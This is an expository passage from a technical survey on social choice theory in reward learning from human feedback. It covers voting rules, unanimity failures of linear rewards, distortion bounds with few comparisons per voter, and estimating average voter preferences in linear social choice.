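In the summary example from Shirali and colleagues, Copeland still selects the medium summary, because medium narrowly beats both of the others. But in their example with x, y and z, it selects y, which has the highest average utility, however often z appears. This is because an output that beats every rival stays first under Copeland however the comparisons are sampled.

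The difficulty is finding out which output most voters prefer. Output y led x by 50.2% to 49.8%, and detecting a lead that small would take more than 200,000 answers about that one pair. With a handful of answers per pair, the majority label would be nearly random.

### When a linear reward overrules everyone

So far, the reward model could give any output any score. A real reward model must also score outputs that nobody has judged, so it calculates scores from features of the text. The simplest version, a linear reward, is a weighted sum of the numbers in an output's embedding. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting a linear reward can violate unanimity: even when every voter prefers one output to another, the other can get the higher reward. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses.

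A version of their construction uses two features, say length and humour. Output k has values (2, 1), l has (1, 1) and m has (0, 0). Two thirds of the voters like length a little and humour a lot, with weights of 1 and 4, so they rank the outputs k, l, m. The other third dislike length and don't care about humour, with weights of −1 and 0, so they rank the outputs m, l, k.

Each pair splits two to one, so by symmetry the best-fitting score for l is midway between those for k and m. Going from l to k adds one unit of length, while going from m to l adds one unit of length and one of humour. Both steps must change the score by the same amount, so the fitted weight on humour is zero. The fitted weight on length is about 0.47.

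Suppose we add a near-copy of m that is 0.01 shorter and 0.005 funnier. The larger group gains 4 × 0.005 − 0.01 = 0.01 in utility. The smaller group also gains 0.01, because the copy is shorter. Everyone prefers the copy, but the fitted reward increases with length and barely depends on humour, so it ranks the copy below m. The full construction also adds near-copies of k and l, which keeps the weights almost unchanged. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but that correcting it establishes the result.

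The failure would remain even if the data identified each voter, because the loss depends only on how many voters prefer each output to each other one. Ge and colleagues also assume that every voter supplies a complete, noise-free ranking. The failure disappears if each output's score can vary freely. When every voter ranks one output above another, the higher one beats the lower one and everything the lower one beats in each voter's ranking, so its Borda score must be higher.

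The repair that Ge and colleagues propose doesn't need identifiers either. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the outputs that a linear reward can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. This requires knowing which output the majority prefers in each pair and which pairs are unanimous, and pooled answers can show both if there are enough per pair. Knowing only the majority preferences is not enough, because Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that uses only those preferences can violate unanimity.

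In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. They compare fitting the reward to spending a limited budget. Disagreement between voters keeps the weights from growing, and the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest feature differences most influence how the budget is spent. The fitted reward can therefore violate a unanimous preference in a direction that few comparisons test.

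This suggests changing the data instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that, under further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the embedding evenly and the two outputs always differ by the same amount. The reward can still violate majority preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues keep the data unchanged and penalise the linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference it violates. On a dataset of real preferences, this reduced violations by 16% compared with the usual Bradley–Terry fit.

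It is unclear how much harm the unanimity failure causes in practice. In the example, the two outputs in the wrong order are almost identical, so choosing the worse one leaves every voter only slightly worse off. Complete agreement among many voters is also rare. And developers often train the embedding along with the final weights, which makes the reward less restricted than these proofs assume.

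### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why standard training works so well even though it can ignore majorities. Developers usually have only one person judge each pair of outputs, as with InstructGPT. Xiao and colleagues proved that when each pair has exactly one judge, RLHF puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and reproduces the majority ranking whenever one exists.

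The proof uses the Copeland result. With one label per pair, each recorded win rate is 1 or 0, so training on the raw answers is the same as training on majority labels. But each "majority" is a single person, so the theorem guarantees only that training respects the recorded labels, which is much weaker than respecting the population's preferences.

The example with outputs a, b and c shows how much weaker. Suppose a different random voter judges each of the three pairs. Output a, the population's Condorcet winner, wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. Output b wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.45 × 0.95, or about 43%. The dataset is therefore more likely to rank b first than a, and training will reproduce that ranking. If one random voter judges all three pairs, a comes first 55% of the time, but the result is just that voter's ranking.

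The theorem also requires one label for every pair. InstructGPT's rankings meet this condition within each ranked set, but no dataset can cover every output a model might write. The condition also fails when several people judge the same pair, as in parts of Meta's Community Alignment data. A reward model trained on all their individual answers then follows Borda again. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental" and recommend majority labels when developers collect several answers per pair.

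Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the reward must also be able to take any value for each output. Real reward models share parameters across outputs and prompts. If thousands of prompts pose nearly the same choice and a different voter answers each, the model has to fit one pattern to all their answers. This is much closer to the setting of the Borda theorem, where many answers about one pair are pooled, than to the setting of Xiao and colleagues.

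Single labels also leave the size of the rewards undetermined. An, Nakshbandi and Du note in *Differential Voting* (2026) that no finite score gap minimises the Bradley–Terry loss for a pair when all its labels agree. A pair with only one label always meets this condition. If the labels for a set of outputs form a consistent ranking, longer training keeps widening the gaps between their scores. The order is right, but the size of the gaps depends on when the developer stops training or how strongly the training penalises large scores. Reinforcement learning uses those gaps, so they affect how far the language model moves towards the winner.

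A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that people often agree. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely share a standard. If nearly everyone prefers the same output to each of its rivals, that output wins under both Borda and Copeland and usually has the highest average utility too.

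## Elections decided from a few comparisons per voter

Before anyone trained a chatbot on comparisons, voting theorists were studying how little voters need to report. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, describe a team of Mars rovers that must agree on one of a million plans over a poor radio link. Each rover would need to send about 20 million bits to report its utility for every plan, but only 20 to name a single plan. With enough voters, the short messages can lead to a choice almost as good as the long ones would.

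### Voting at random in proportion to utility

This is the voting model from the first section. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, and the voter names one alternative (an option in the election) with probability equal to the voter's utility for it. The vote count for an alternative is therefore an unbiased estimate of its total utility across voters.

Here is an example with three alternatives:

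| Share of voters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | a |
| 35% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | c |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | b |
| All voters | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 | |

If all voters name their favourite, a wins with 40% and b comes last, although b has nearly twice the social welfare of either rival. If 1,000 voters instead randomize their answers as prescribed, the expected counts are 260 for a, 500 for b and 240 for c. Each count typically differs from its expected value by 12 to 15 votes, so b is almost certain to win.

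Voters have to randomise their answers because one vote can't show how much a voter likes the runner-up. Under any fixed instruction, all voters in the largest group vote the same way. When they randomise, about 40% of them vote for b, so the group's total reflects how much its members like b.

Caragiannis and Procaccia proved that no fixed instruction for turning utilities into a single vote can avoid this problem. With m alternatives, the distortion is at least some constant times m². The proof uses voters who value two alternatives at 0.5 each and the rest at 0. Under a fixed instruction, all voters with the same pair vote for the same one of the two, so some alternative a loses at least half of its pairs. Suppose there are 101 alternatives, a loses to 50 of them, and the voters are split into 51 equal blocks. In 50 of the blocks, voters split their utility between a and one of the alternatives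 that beat it, so nobody votes for a. In the last block, voters spread their utility evenly over the other 50 alternatives and all vote for the same one, b. Then b ties for first place with a social welfare of about 0.0004, while a has 0.49 and no votes. If b wins the tie, social welfare is 1,250 times lower than if a had won.

With random votes from n voters, the distortion is at most

1 / (1 − 4√(m ln n / n)),

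as long as the term after the minus sign is less than 1. For ten alternatives, that gives 1.16 with 100,000 voters and 1.05 with a million.

A rover can follow this instruction, but a person would have to know their own utilities and randomise accurately. Ordinary noise in people's answers could provide the randomness if the chance of picking an alternative increased linearly with its utility. Gölz and colleagues point out that it does not under the Bradley–Terry model.

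### What a full ranking leaves out

In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2012) considered human voters who honestly rank all m alternatives, and kept the assumption that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Even so, any rule that uses only rankings has a distortion of at least order √m, including rules that pick the winner by lottery.

Suppose ten equal groups of voters each have a different favourite among 100 alternatives. Any lottery over the alternatives must give at least one of those favourites a chance of 10% or less. If the group behind that favourite values it at 1 and everything else at 0, while all other voters value every alternative at 0.01, the favourite has a social welfare of 0.109 and every other alternative has 0.009. The lottery's expected welfare is then at most 0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.019, which is 5.7 times lower than the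 favourite's. The rankings would be the same whichever group cared, so no rule could use them to identify the best alternative, even with more voters.

*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) gives a lottery that achieves distortion of order √m, so this limit is tight. Without a lottery, the best distortion is of order m². According to Anshelevich and colleagues, electing the alternative with the most first places achieves this. At least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its social welfare is at least 1/m². No alternative's social welfare can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most of order m².

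A long ranking can therefore be uninformative. *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) summarises results by Mandal and co-authors on how much voters must communicate about their utilities. To achieve a distortion of d with m alternatives, each voter must send m/d bits if the method of collecting them is deterministic and m/d³ if it is randomised, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 900 alternatives and a distortion of 5, that is 180 bits and about 7 bits respectively. A full ranking of 900 alternatives contains about 7,500 bits, yet Boutilier and colleagues proved that no rule based on such rankings can guarantee a distortion below 10.

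These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. In *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024) simulated majority votes between two alternatives, using random utilities and real ratings of bars. Average distortion was highest with only two voters, at about 1.11, and fell towards 1 as the number of voters grew.

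A ranking can hint at strength of preference. Suppose 51% of voters rank x first and y second, with 100 other alternatives below. The other 49% rank y first and x last. x wins a direct comparison with y, but the rankings suggest that the second group feels more strongly. Borda's rule uses this information and picks y.

### When cost is distance

Another line of work models voters and alternatives as points in a space, such as a map of political opinions, and assumes that voters prefer nearer alternatives. The voting rule has no access to these positions. Metric distortion is the worst-case ratio between voters' average distance to the chosen alternative and the lowest average distance to any alternative.

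Distance limits how wrong a vote can go. Suppose a share p of voters prefer a to b, and let D be the distance between a and b. Each of these voters is at least D/2 from b, since anyone closer to b than that would prefer b. The average cost of b is therefore at least pD/2. The remaining voters prefer b, but each is at most D farther from a than from b. Choosing a instead of b therefore adds at most (1 − p)D to the average cost, and

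cost of a / cost of b ≤ 1 + (1 − p)D / (pD/2) = 2/p − 1.

If half the voters prefer a to b, their average distance from a is at most 3 times their average distance from b. If only 10% prefer a, the limit is 19 times. The ratio reaches 3 when half the voters are at b and the other half are midway between a and b but pick a. If D is the distance between a and b, the average distance is then 0.75D from a and 0.25D from b.

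With full rankings, a factor of 3 is also the best possible guarantee for any number of alternatives, unless the rule uses a lottery. In 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule that achieves it. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) reports that the best possible factor for lotteries is between 2.1126 and 2.1248.

### A limited number of comparisons per voter

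When each voter makes only a few comparisons, the number of alternatives matters again. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha (*Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, 2024) studied rules that ask each voter for at most t comparisons, with RLHF as one of their motivating examples. They argue that distance is a natural way to model preferences over AI outputs if each person has an ideal output and likes other outputs less the more they differ from it.

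The rules choose both the questions and the winner. A question may depend on other voters' answers, the same voter's earlier answers, both or neither. Using other voters' answers is impossible if everyone votes at once, and some designers may want to avoid it so that when a voter arrives doesn't affect what they are asked.

| Questions may use other voters' answers | Questions may use the voter's own earlier answers | Best possible distortion | Effect of doubling t |
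|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Order m/t | Halves it |
| Yes | No | At least order m/t, at most order m/t + log m | Roughly halves it while t is small |
| No | Yes | Order m²/t², give or take a factor of log² t | Cuts it to roughly a quarter |
| No | No | Order m²/t | Halves it |

With one comparison per voter, there are no earlier answers from the same voter to use, so the best distortion is of order m if questions can depend on other voters' answers and of order m² if they can't. Letting the rule return to voters later would not improve any of these orders.

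The lower limit of m/t comes from alternatives that hardly anyone has judged. With 100 alternatives and one comparison per voter, some alternative a appears in the questions of at most 2% of voters, because each comparison covers only two alternatives. Suppose the other 98% are at the same point as all the other alternatives, a is at distance 2 from that point, and the 2% are halfway between the two. The voters' average distance is then 1.98 to a and 0.02 to any other alternative. If the 98% are at a instead, these averages are reversed. The voters could give the same answers in both cases, so the average distance to the alternative the rule chooses may be 99 times the minimum.

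Ebadian and colleagues match this order with a knockout. If each voter makes t comparisons, each round gives a fresh group of voters t + 1 of the remaining alternatives. Each voter in half the group nominates their favourite. The others then take turns cancelling one nomination of the alternative they like least among those still nominated, until one survives. With m alternatives, the distortion is at most 8⌈(m − 1)/t⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 alternatives, that is 793 with one comparison per voter, 401 with two and 9 with 99.

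If the developer must fix all questions in advance, the rule assigns the possible pairs evenly across the voters. It then picks an alternative that, for every rival, either beats that rival or beats another alternative that does. With 100 alternatives there are 4,950 pairs, so if each voter makes one comparison, about one voter in 4,950 compares any given pair. The proof then guarantees only that the distortion is at most about 20,000. If a and b are everyone's top two, only direct comparisons of a and b help to choose between them, and very few voters are asked to make that comparison.

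Choosing each comparison based on the voter's earlier answers helps because some answers follow from others. For example, a voter can sort eight alternatives with 17 comparisons, and the resulting order gives their preference on all 28 pairs. The saving grows with the number of comparisons per voter, so it matters little when each voter makes only one or two.

Much better guarantees are possible when voters answer more questions. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides and Fotakis, 2021) analyses a knockout tournament in which a majority of all voters decides each match. For m alternatives, the tournament needs m − 1 matches and has a distortion of order log m. With fewer matches, the distortion is unbounded because the alternatives fall into at least two groups that no match connects.

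Ebadian and colleagues asked whether order m comparisons per voter are enough for constant distortion when the questions a voter gets can't depend on other voters' answers. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, achieve a distortion of 4.236 with that many comparisons, but in two rounds. In the first, voters name their favourites. In the second, each voter goes down their own ranking, approving alternatives until the approved ones include the favourites of about 38% of voters. Because this cutoff depends on other voters' favourites, the original question remains open.

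### The random referee

The limits in the table apply to rules that don't use chance. A rule that uses chance can work with only three voters, however many alternatives there are, if some of those voters do more than compare two alternatives. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule that draws three voters at random. Two of them each name their favourite among all the alternatives, and the third, the referee, picks the winner from those two. The expected cost is at most 4.583 times the lowest possible, for an electorate of any size.

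An even simpler rule, called random dictatorship, picks one random voter and elects that person's favourite. Its distortion is at most 3, which is lower than the referee rule's bound, but it has a greater risk of a very bad result. If 99% of voters live in one town, 1% live in another far away, and each town has its own favourite, random dictatorship elects the distant town's favourite 1% of the time. The referee rule does so only if at least two of its three voters come from the distant town, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

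Fain and colleagues measure this risk by squaring the cost ratio before averaging, which gives more weight to rare but very bad outcomes. The single comparison made by the random referee keeps this average at or below 21. For any rule that uses only each voter's top few alternatives, the average can grow in proportion to the number of alternatives, even if every voter is included.

The comparison also helps in the special case where voters and alternatives are points on a plane and each voter's favourite alternative is at the voter's own location. The random referee then has a distortion below 1.97, while the distortion of rules that use only top choices approaches 2 as the numbers of voters and alternatives grow.

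Only the referee makes just one comparison. A proposer who compares pairs to find their favourite of 100 alternatives needs 99 comparisons, so the rule reduces the number of voters needed but not the effort per voter. It also doesn't become more accurate as the population grows, because it always uses three voters. Fain and colleagues suggest running such a rule to generate a list of candidates for a more thorough vote.

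### The need for a short list

All of these rules need a fixed list of alternatives, and most of the guarantees for brief answers also need the list to be short. A developer choosing among five finished models has such a list, though it would be easier to ask voters to rank all five and get a distortion of 3. In training, the alternatives are all the texts a model could write. A 50-word reply with just two options for each word has 2⁵⁰ versions, or about a quadrillion. If each voter made one comparison, it would take more than 500 trillion voters to include every version even once.

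Training data also lacks the repeated votes these rules rely on. A knockout needs a whole group of voters to judge the same few alternatives before the next group starts. In preference datasets, the prompt and outputs usually change before that can happen, often after one person's answer. The distance results also assume that voters always pick the nearer alternative.

In the random referee mechanism, proposers don't have to search the whole list if they can write their own proposals, as Fain and colleagues imagine for city budgets. But writing a good output takes much more work than comparing two.

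Ebadian and colleagues accept that their bounds become useless when there are too many alternatives for each to appear in at least one question. They suggest one solution, which is to assume that the alternatives can be described by only a few features. An answer about two texts could then also be evidence about texts that nobody has compared.

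## One comparison per voter when utility is linear in the embedding

When outputs are described by features, a developer can estimate how much weight voters put on each feature and then calculate the welfare of any text, without measuring each text separately. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge and colleagues proved that one comparison per voter is enough for this, however many outputs there are. The proof makes strong assumptions about voters' utilities and about the questions a developer can ask.

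### Voters and questions as directions

An embedding φ lists d numbers that describe a prompt and an output together. A voter's type θ lists d weights, and the voter's utility is

θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d.

This model, called linear social choice, comes from a 2024 paper by Ge and colleagues, which showed that a linear reward can contradict a unanimous preference. The 2026 paper adds the assumption that every type has length 1, meaning that its squared weights sum to 1. The types are therefore points on a circle of radius 1 when there are two features, and on a sphere of radius 1 when there are three.

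When a voter compares outputs with embeddings φ and φ′, only the difference q = φ − φ′ matters. The voter prefers the first output if θ·q is positive, meaning that q points within 90 degrees of θ. We record this answer as 1 and the opposite answer as 0. Making q longer doesn't change the answer, so only its direction affects the answer. Ge and colleagues assume that for every direction, the developer can find a prompt and two outputs whose embeddings differ in that direction.

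The average type θ̄ contains the average of each weight across all voters. Because utility is a weighted sum, the average of θ·φ over voters equals θ̄·φ. The d numbers in θ̄ therefore determine the social welfare of every output.

### Why one answer per voter reveals the average type

If we asked a single voter about every direction, we could multiply each answer by its question q and average the results. Only the questions the voter answers with 1 would contribute, since the others are multiplied by 0.

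Now split each q into a part along θ and a part at right angles to θ. Reversing the second part gives another question, which is equally likely and gets the same answer. In the average, the parts at right angles cancel and only the part along θ remains. Its size is the same for every voter, because no direction is special when all are equally likely. Therefore

average over q of (answer × q) = c_d θ,

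where c_d is a constant that depends only on the number of features. It is 1/π for two features and 1/4 for three. In general,

c_d = Γ(d/2) / (2√π Γ((d+1)/2)),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For large d this is close to 1/√(2πd), so c_d is about 0.04 when d = 100.

In practice each voter answers only one question, which the developer draws at random. Averaging over voters as well as questions replaces θ by its average:

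average over voters and questions of (answer × q) = c_d θ̄.

The left side depends only on the share of voters who would answer 1 to each question, and the developer could learn those shares from unlimited voters. Dividing by c_d then gives θ̄. Two populations with different average types must answer at least some questions differently, so the average type is identifiable, and so is the output with the highest welfare. The developer has to record each question but not who answered it.

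Economists had already studied almost the same problem. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) considers people who each make one yes-or-no choice according to their own hidden weights. From these choices we can learn how much more common each set of weights is than its exact opposite, but not how common the two are combined. The difference is enough to find the average weights, because opposite weights cancel, but not the second moment.

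### An example with two features

Suppose the two features are warmth and detail. Sixty percent of voters care only about warmth and have type (1, 0), while the other 40% care only about detail and have type (0, 1). Output a has embedding (1, 0) and output b has embedding (0, 2).

In a head-to-head vote, a beats b by 60% to 40%. But b has higher welfare, 0.8 compared with 0.6, because it gives a utility of 2 to 40% of voters, while a gives a utility of 1 to 60%.

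We can see what the estimator does by sorting the random questions into four groups, according to whether the first output is warmer and whether it is more detailed. Each group contains a quarter of the questions.

| First output compared with the second | Share answering 1 | Average q in this group |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer and more detailed | 100% | (0.64, 0.64) |
| Warmer but less detailed | 60% | (0.64, −0.64) |
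| Colder but more detailed | 40% | (−0.64, 0.64) |
| Colder and less detailed | 0% | (−0.64, −0.64) |

Multiplying each average q by its share and averaging the four rows gives (0.191, 0.127). Dividing by c₂ = 1/π gives (0.6, 0.4), the true average type. The estimated welfare is then 0.6 for a and 0.8 for b, so the estimator picks b. With 1,000 voters answering one random question each, it would pick b about 96% of the time.

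The average weight on each feature came from the voters' answers, and the amount of each feature came from the embeddings. No voter reported that b was worth 2 to the minority. The head-to-head vote does not use the amounts, so its result would have been the same if b had been (0, 0.1).

Standard reward training would also pick b if the questions covered all directions evenly and the two outputs always differed by the same amount. When a developer fits a linear reward w·φ with the Bradley–Terry loss, training converges where the average of (answer × q) equals the average of (predicted probability × q). The first average points along θ̄, as shown above. The second points along w by the same cancellation, so w and θ̄ point the same way and rank outputs identically. This fits Hollender and Kraiczy's finding that, with such questions, a linear reward does not contradict a unanimous preference,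 because if every voter gives one output a higher utility than another, the average voter does too.

### How many voters it takes

Ge and colleagues proved that a number of voters of order

(d/ε²) log(1/δ)

is enough to estimate the average type to within a distance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If no embedding is longer than B, the error in any output's welfare is then at most εB. The output with the highest estimated welfare is within 2εB of the best, since the developer may overrate the chosen output by εB and underrate the best one by as much.

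The theorem gives only the order of growth, but the constant is easy to calculate. Each answer of 1 contributes a vector of length 1/c_d to the estimate, and each answer of 0 contributes nothing. Half of the answers are 1 on average, so the mean squared length is 1/(2c_d²), or about πd. With T voters, the mean squared error is therefore about πd/T. For 100 features, a typical error of 0.1 requires about 31,000 voters.

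If we record a preference for the second output as −1 instead of 0, and divide by 2c_d, the number of voters needed falls to about 16,000. Those answers then count as evidence for the opposite direction instead of being discarded. If voters could report their whole type, 100 would be enough.

The theorem needs so many voters largely because its guarantee covers all outputs at once. For a single output of length 1, chosen in advance, a similar calculation gives a standard error of about √(π/T), which doesn't depend on the number of features. With about 300 voters, the standard error is about 0.1. A developer with a short list of finished outputs could therefore manage with far fewer voters. In training, however, the language model searches a huge set of possible outputs for high scores and will tend to find ones whose welfare the developer has overestimated, so the guarantee for all outputs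 matters more.

The number of features can be a problem because the internal representations of language models often have thousands. With 4,000 features, estimating the average type with an error of 0.1 would take about 1.3 million voters, or half that with the −1 coding. Any method will need more voters as the number of features, d, grows. For the closely related task of estimating an average of d numbers from short messages, *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves that the total number of bits must grow at least in proportion to d.

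Fewer comparisons may be enough if only a few features matter. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes the same kind of averaging in one-bit compressed sensing, where engineers recover an unknown signal from yes-or-no measurements. If they know in advance that the signal has a simple structure, such as mostly zero entries, they can recover it from far fewer measurements than d would suggest.

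A divided population needs more voters than a united one. In the example with warmth and detail, the average type has length 0.72, so an error of 0.1 is tolerable. If opposing tastes nearly cancel and leave an average of length 0.1, the same error could reverse the ranking of most outputs. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 100 times as many voters. When tastes nearly cancel, the outputs are also closer in welfare, so choosing the wrong one would do less harm on average, although it might matter a great deal to particular voters.

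### Noisy answers

The proof still works when voters sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each voter gives the wrong answer with probability η, whatever the question. The average of (answer × q) still points along θ̄, but its length is multiplied by 1 − 2η. The developer can correct for this but needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many voters.

Ge and colleagues extend the theorem to Bradley–Terry noise and other models in which the chance of preferring an output depends only on the utility gap. The cancellation still works because two questions with the same component along θ have the same chance of getting a 1. The constant c_d is largest when voters always pick the output with the higher utility, and noise makes it smaller.

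With many features, the loss can be severe. A random direction in 100 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given voter's type, so the two outputs in a question of length 1 typically differ in utility by only about 0.1. With β = 1, a Bradley–Terry voter then picks the better output only about 52% of the time. When typical gaps are this small compared with the noise, the mean squared error is roughly 8d²/(β²T), by the same calculation as before. An error of 0.1 would take about 8 million voters with β = 1, instead of 31,000, and about 120,000 with β = 10.

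Showing voters pairs that differ more has the same effect as raising β, since multiplying q by 10 multiplies every utility gap by 10. The size of the difference therefore matters as well as its direction when answers are noisy. The proof uses questions of length 1, so the developer must be able to control how far apart the two outputs are.

### The equal-length assumption

Giving every type length 1 assumes that all voters care equally strongly. This assumption can't be tested from the voters' answers, because a voter of type (10, 0) answers every noise-free comparison the same way as a voter of type (1, 0). Gautier and Kitamura also set the length to 1 for this reason.

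In the example with warmth and detail, suppose the 60% who want warmth really have type (2, 0). Output a then has welfare 1.2, and b still has 0.8. The voters' answers don't change, so the estimator still picks b, which is now the wrong choice. Output b is no longer the best once the majority's preference is more than a third stronger than the minority's.

One can defend the assumption as a fairness rule rather than as a fact about voters. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, note that fixing the size of every voter's type can be seen as giving all voters equal influence. They also fix the size of the outputs' embeddings, because otherwise a single voter who loves one feature could outweigh everyone else if some output had an enormous amount of it.

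Voters' influence can be equalised in more than one way, and the choice can change which output wins. Suppose 55% of voters care only about warmth, and 45% care equally about detail and humour. Output a has one unit of warmth, while b has one unit each of detail and humour. If each voter's type (their vector of weights) has length 1, the second group puts a weight of 0.71 on each of its features, and b wins with a welfare of 0.64 against 0.55. If the weights must add up to 1 instead, the second group's weights are 0.5 each, and a wins with 0.55 against 0.45.

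The units of the features also affect which output wins. In the 60–40 example, suppose the developer measures detail in units twice as large. Output b becomes (0, 1), but the type of the voters who want detail remains (0, 1) because its length must be 1. The welfare of b falls to 0.4, so a wins, although no voter's preferences have changed. The scale of an embedding therefore determines how much one voter's gain counts against another's, and developers take that scale from a language model that nobody trained for this purpose.

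Signal-processing researchers have a way to measure length. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) adds a known offset b to each measurement before recording its sign, which makes both the length and the direction of a signal recoverable. In an election, the voter might choose between one output and another that comes with a small bonus. If the developer drew the offset uniformly from a range from −R to R that covered every voter's utility gap, the chance of an answer of 1 would be

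(θ·q + R) / (2R).

This is linear in the utility gap, so the share of voters who answer 1 would give the average gap without any assumption about length. However, the bonus would have to be worth the same to every voter, which rules out a one-dollar payment because a dollar is worth more to some people than to others.

### When utility is not a weighted sum

In a linear model, a voter who likes a feature always wants more of it. If length is the only feature, a voter can like the longest or the shortest summary best, but never the medium one. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with three outputs on a line, where a linear utility can produce only two of the six possible rankings.

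More features allow more rankings, but the restriction remains severe. With two features and ten outputs, turning θ through a full circle produces every achievable ranking. Two outputs swap places when θ is perpendicular to the difference between their embeddings, which happens twice for each of the 45 pairs, so at most 90 of the 3,628,800 rankings are achievable. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that most rankings are unavailable whenever the number of outputs exceeds d + 1.

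A richer embedding can represent some preferences that a simpler one cannot. For example, a voter who prefers medium-length summaries can put weight on a feature that measures how close a summary is to medium length. The case for linearity relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that some high-level concepts correspond approximately to directions in a language model's embeddings. Hollender and Kraiczy call linear preferences a simplifying assumption, which they think is more realistic when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, than when they are a crowd of people.

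Unlike the equal-length assumption, linearity has consequences that a developer can check. Gautier and Kitamura show that in their model, the share of people who answer yes can depend only on the direction of the question. Two pairs of outputs that differ in the same direction should therefore split voters in the same way. If most people prefer a medium summary to a short one but don't prefer a long summary to a medium one, length alone cannot explain their choices. The estimator would still return average weights if linearity failed, and a developer could not detect the failure from the weights alone.

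### Questions in every direction

The averaging argument assumes that questions cover all directions evenly, but a developer can correct for uneven coverage. Gautier and Kitamura divide each answer's contribution by how common its question's direction is, so that answers to rare questions count for more. The correction makes the estimate noisier. If half of the directions supply 95% of the questions and the other half supply 5%, the developer needs about five times as many voters as with even coverage. Answers in very rare directions can get enormous weights, so Gautier and Kitamura set a minimum for the divisor. This reduces the noise but introduces some bias.

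No weighting can make up for missing directions. Suppose the warmer of two outputs is always the more detailed one as well. Then everyone prefers the same output in every pair, both in the 60–40 population and in one with the shares reversed. The two populations give identical answers even though their average types are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). A language model can easily cause this problem if its replies to a prompt are too alike, as they often were in the Community Alignment tests.

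A developer may also find it hard to turn a direction into text. The developer can easily calculate that two embeddings should differ by a certain list of 100 numbers, but writing two sensible replies that differ by exactly those numbers is much harder. Ge and colleagues call this an engineering challenge and leave open what a developer can learn when only some questions are available.

Voters must also be assigned to questions independently of their types. This condition fails if people write their own prompts, as visitors to Arena do. Programmers might ask mostly about code and novelists mostly about prose. The answers about code would then reflect the programmers' weights, and the average of (answer × q) would no longer point along the average type. Collecting more votes from the same site would not remove the error, but showing each visitor a randomly chosen prompt and pair of replies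 would.

### When the votes are already fixed

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik studied linear utilities when each voter has ranked a fixed set of outputs, so they could not choose which questions to ask. They analyze the distortion for the worst set of types consistent with the rankings. They assume that the entries of each type and each embedding are at least zero and, for their main results, add up to 1. The extended version of *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) also covers vectors of length 1.

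| Voting rule | Best possible distortion, entries adding up to 1 | Best possible distortion, vectors of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery that uses the embeddings | Order √d | Between order d^(1/4) and order √d |
| No lottery, uses the embeddings | Between order d² and order d³ | Between order d^(3/2) and order d² |
| Lottery that uses only the rankings | Between order √d and order d | Between order d^(1/4) and order d |

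These bounds depend on the number of features, d, not the number of outputs, so adding a million near-copies of an output leaves them unchanged. This is an advantage over the bounds for elections without features. It is still unknown whether a rule that uses neither a lottery nor the embeddings can achieve a bound that depends only on d.

The rule behind the d³ bound shortlists the output that has the most of each feature, then elects the shortlisted output with the most first places. When weights add up to 1, every voter has a weight of at least 1/d on some feature. The researchers also assume that the outputs are varied enough for any voter's type to be a mixture of their embeddings, so the output shortlisted for that feature scores at least 1/d on it. Each voter's favourite on the shortlist is therefore worth at least 1/d² to that voter. The shortlist has at most d outputs, so at least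 1/d of the voters choose the winner, and its welfare is at least 1/d³, while no output's welfare can exceed 1.

These rankings can contain many comparisons per voter, yet they give a weaker guarantee than one well-chosen comparison per voter. Suppose each output has only one feature. Ranking the outputs then reveals the order of a voter's weights but not their sizes. A voter who ranks warmth above detail may care about almost nothing but warmth, or may value the two almost equally. A developer who can create new pairs could ask some voters whether they prefer one unit of warmth to two units of detail, and ask others about different ratios. Across the population, their answers reveal how large the average weights are.

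The two results also measure success differently. The theorem for one comparison bounds the difference between the welfare of the best output and that of the chosen output, while distortion is the ratio of the two. If the best output has a welfare of 0.02 and the developer chooses one with 0.001, the difference is only 0.019, but the distortion is 20.

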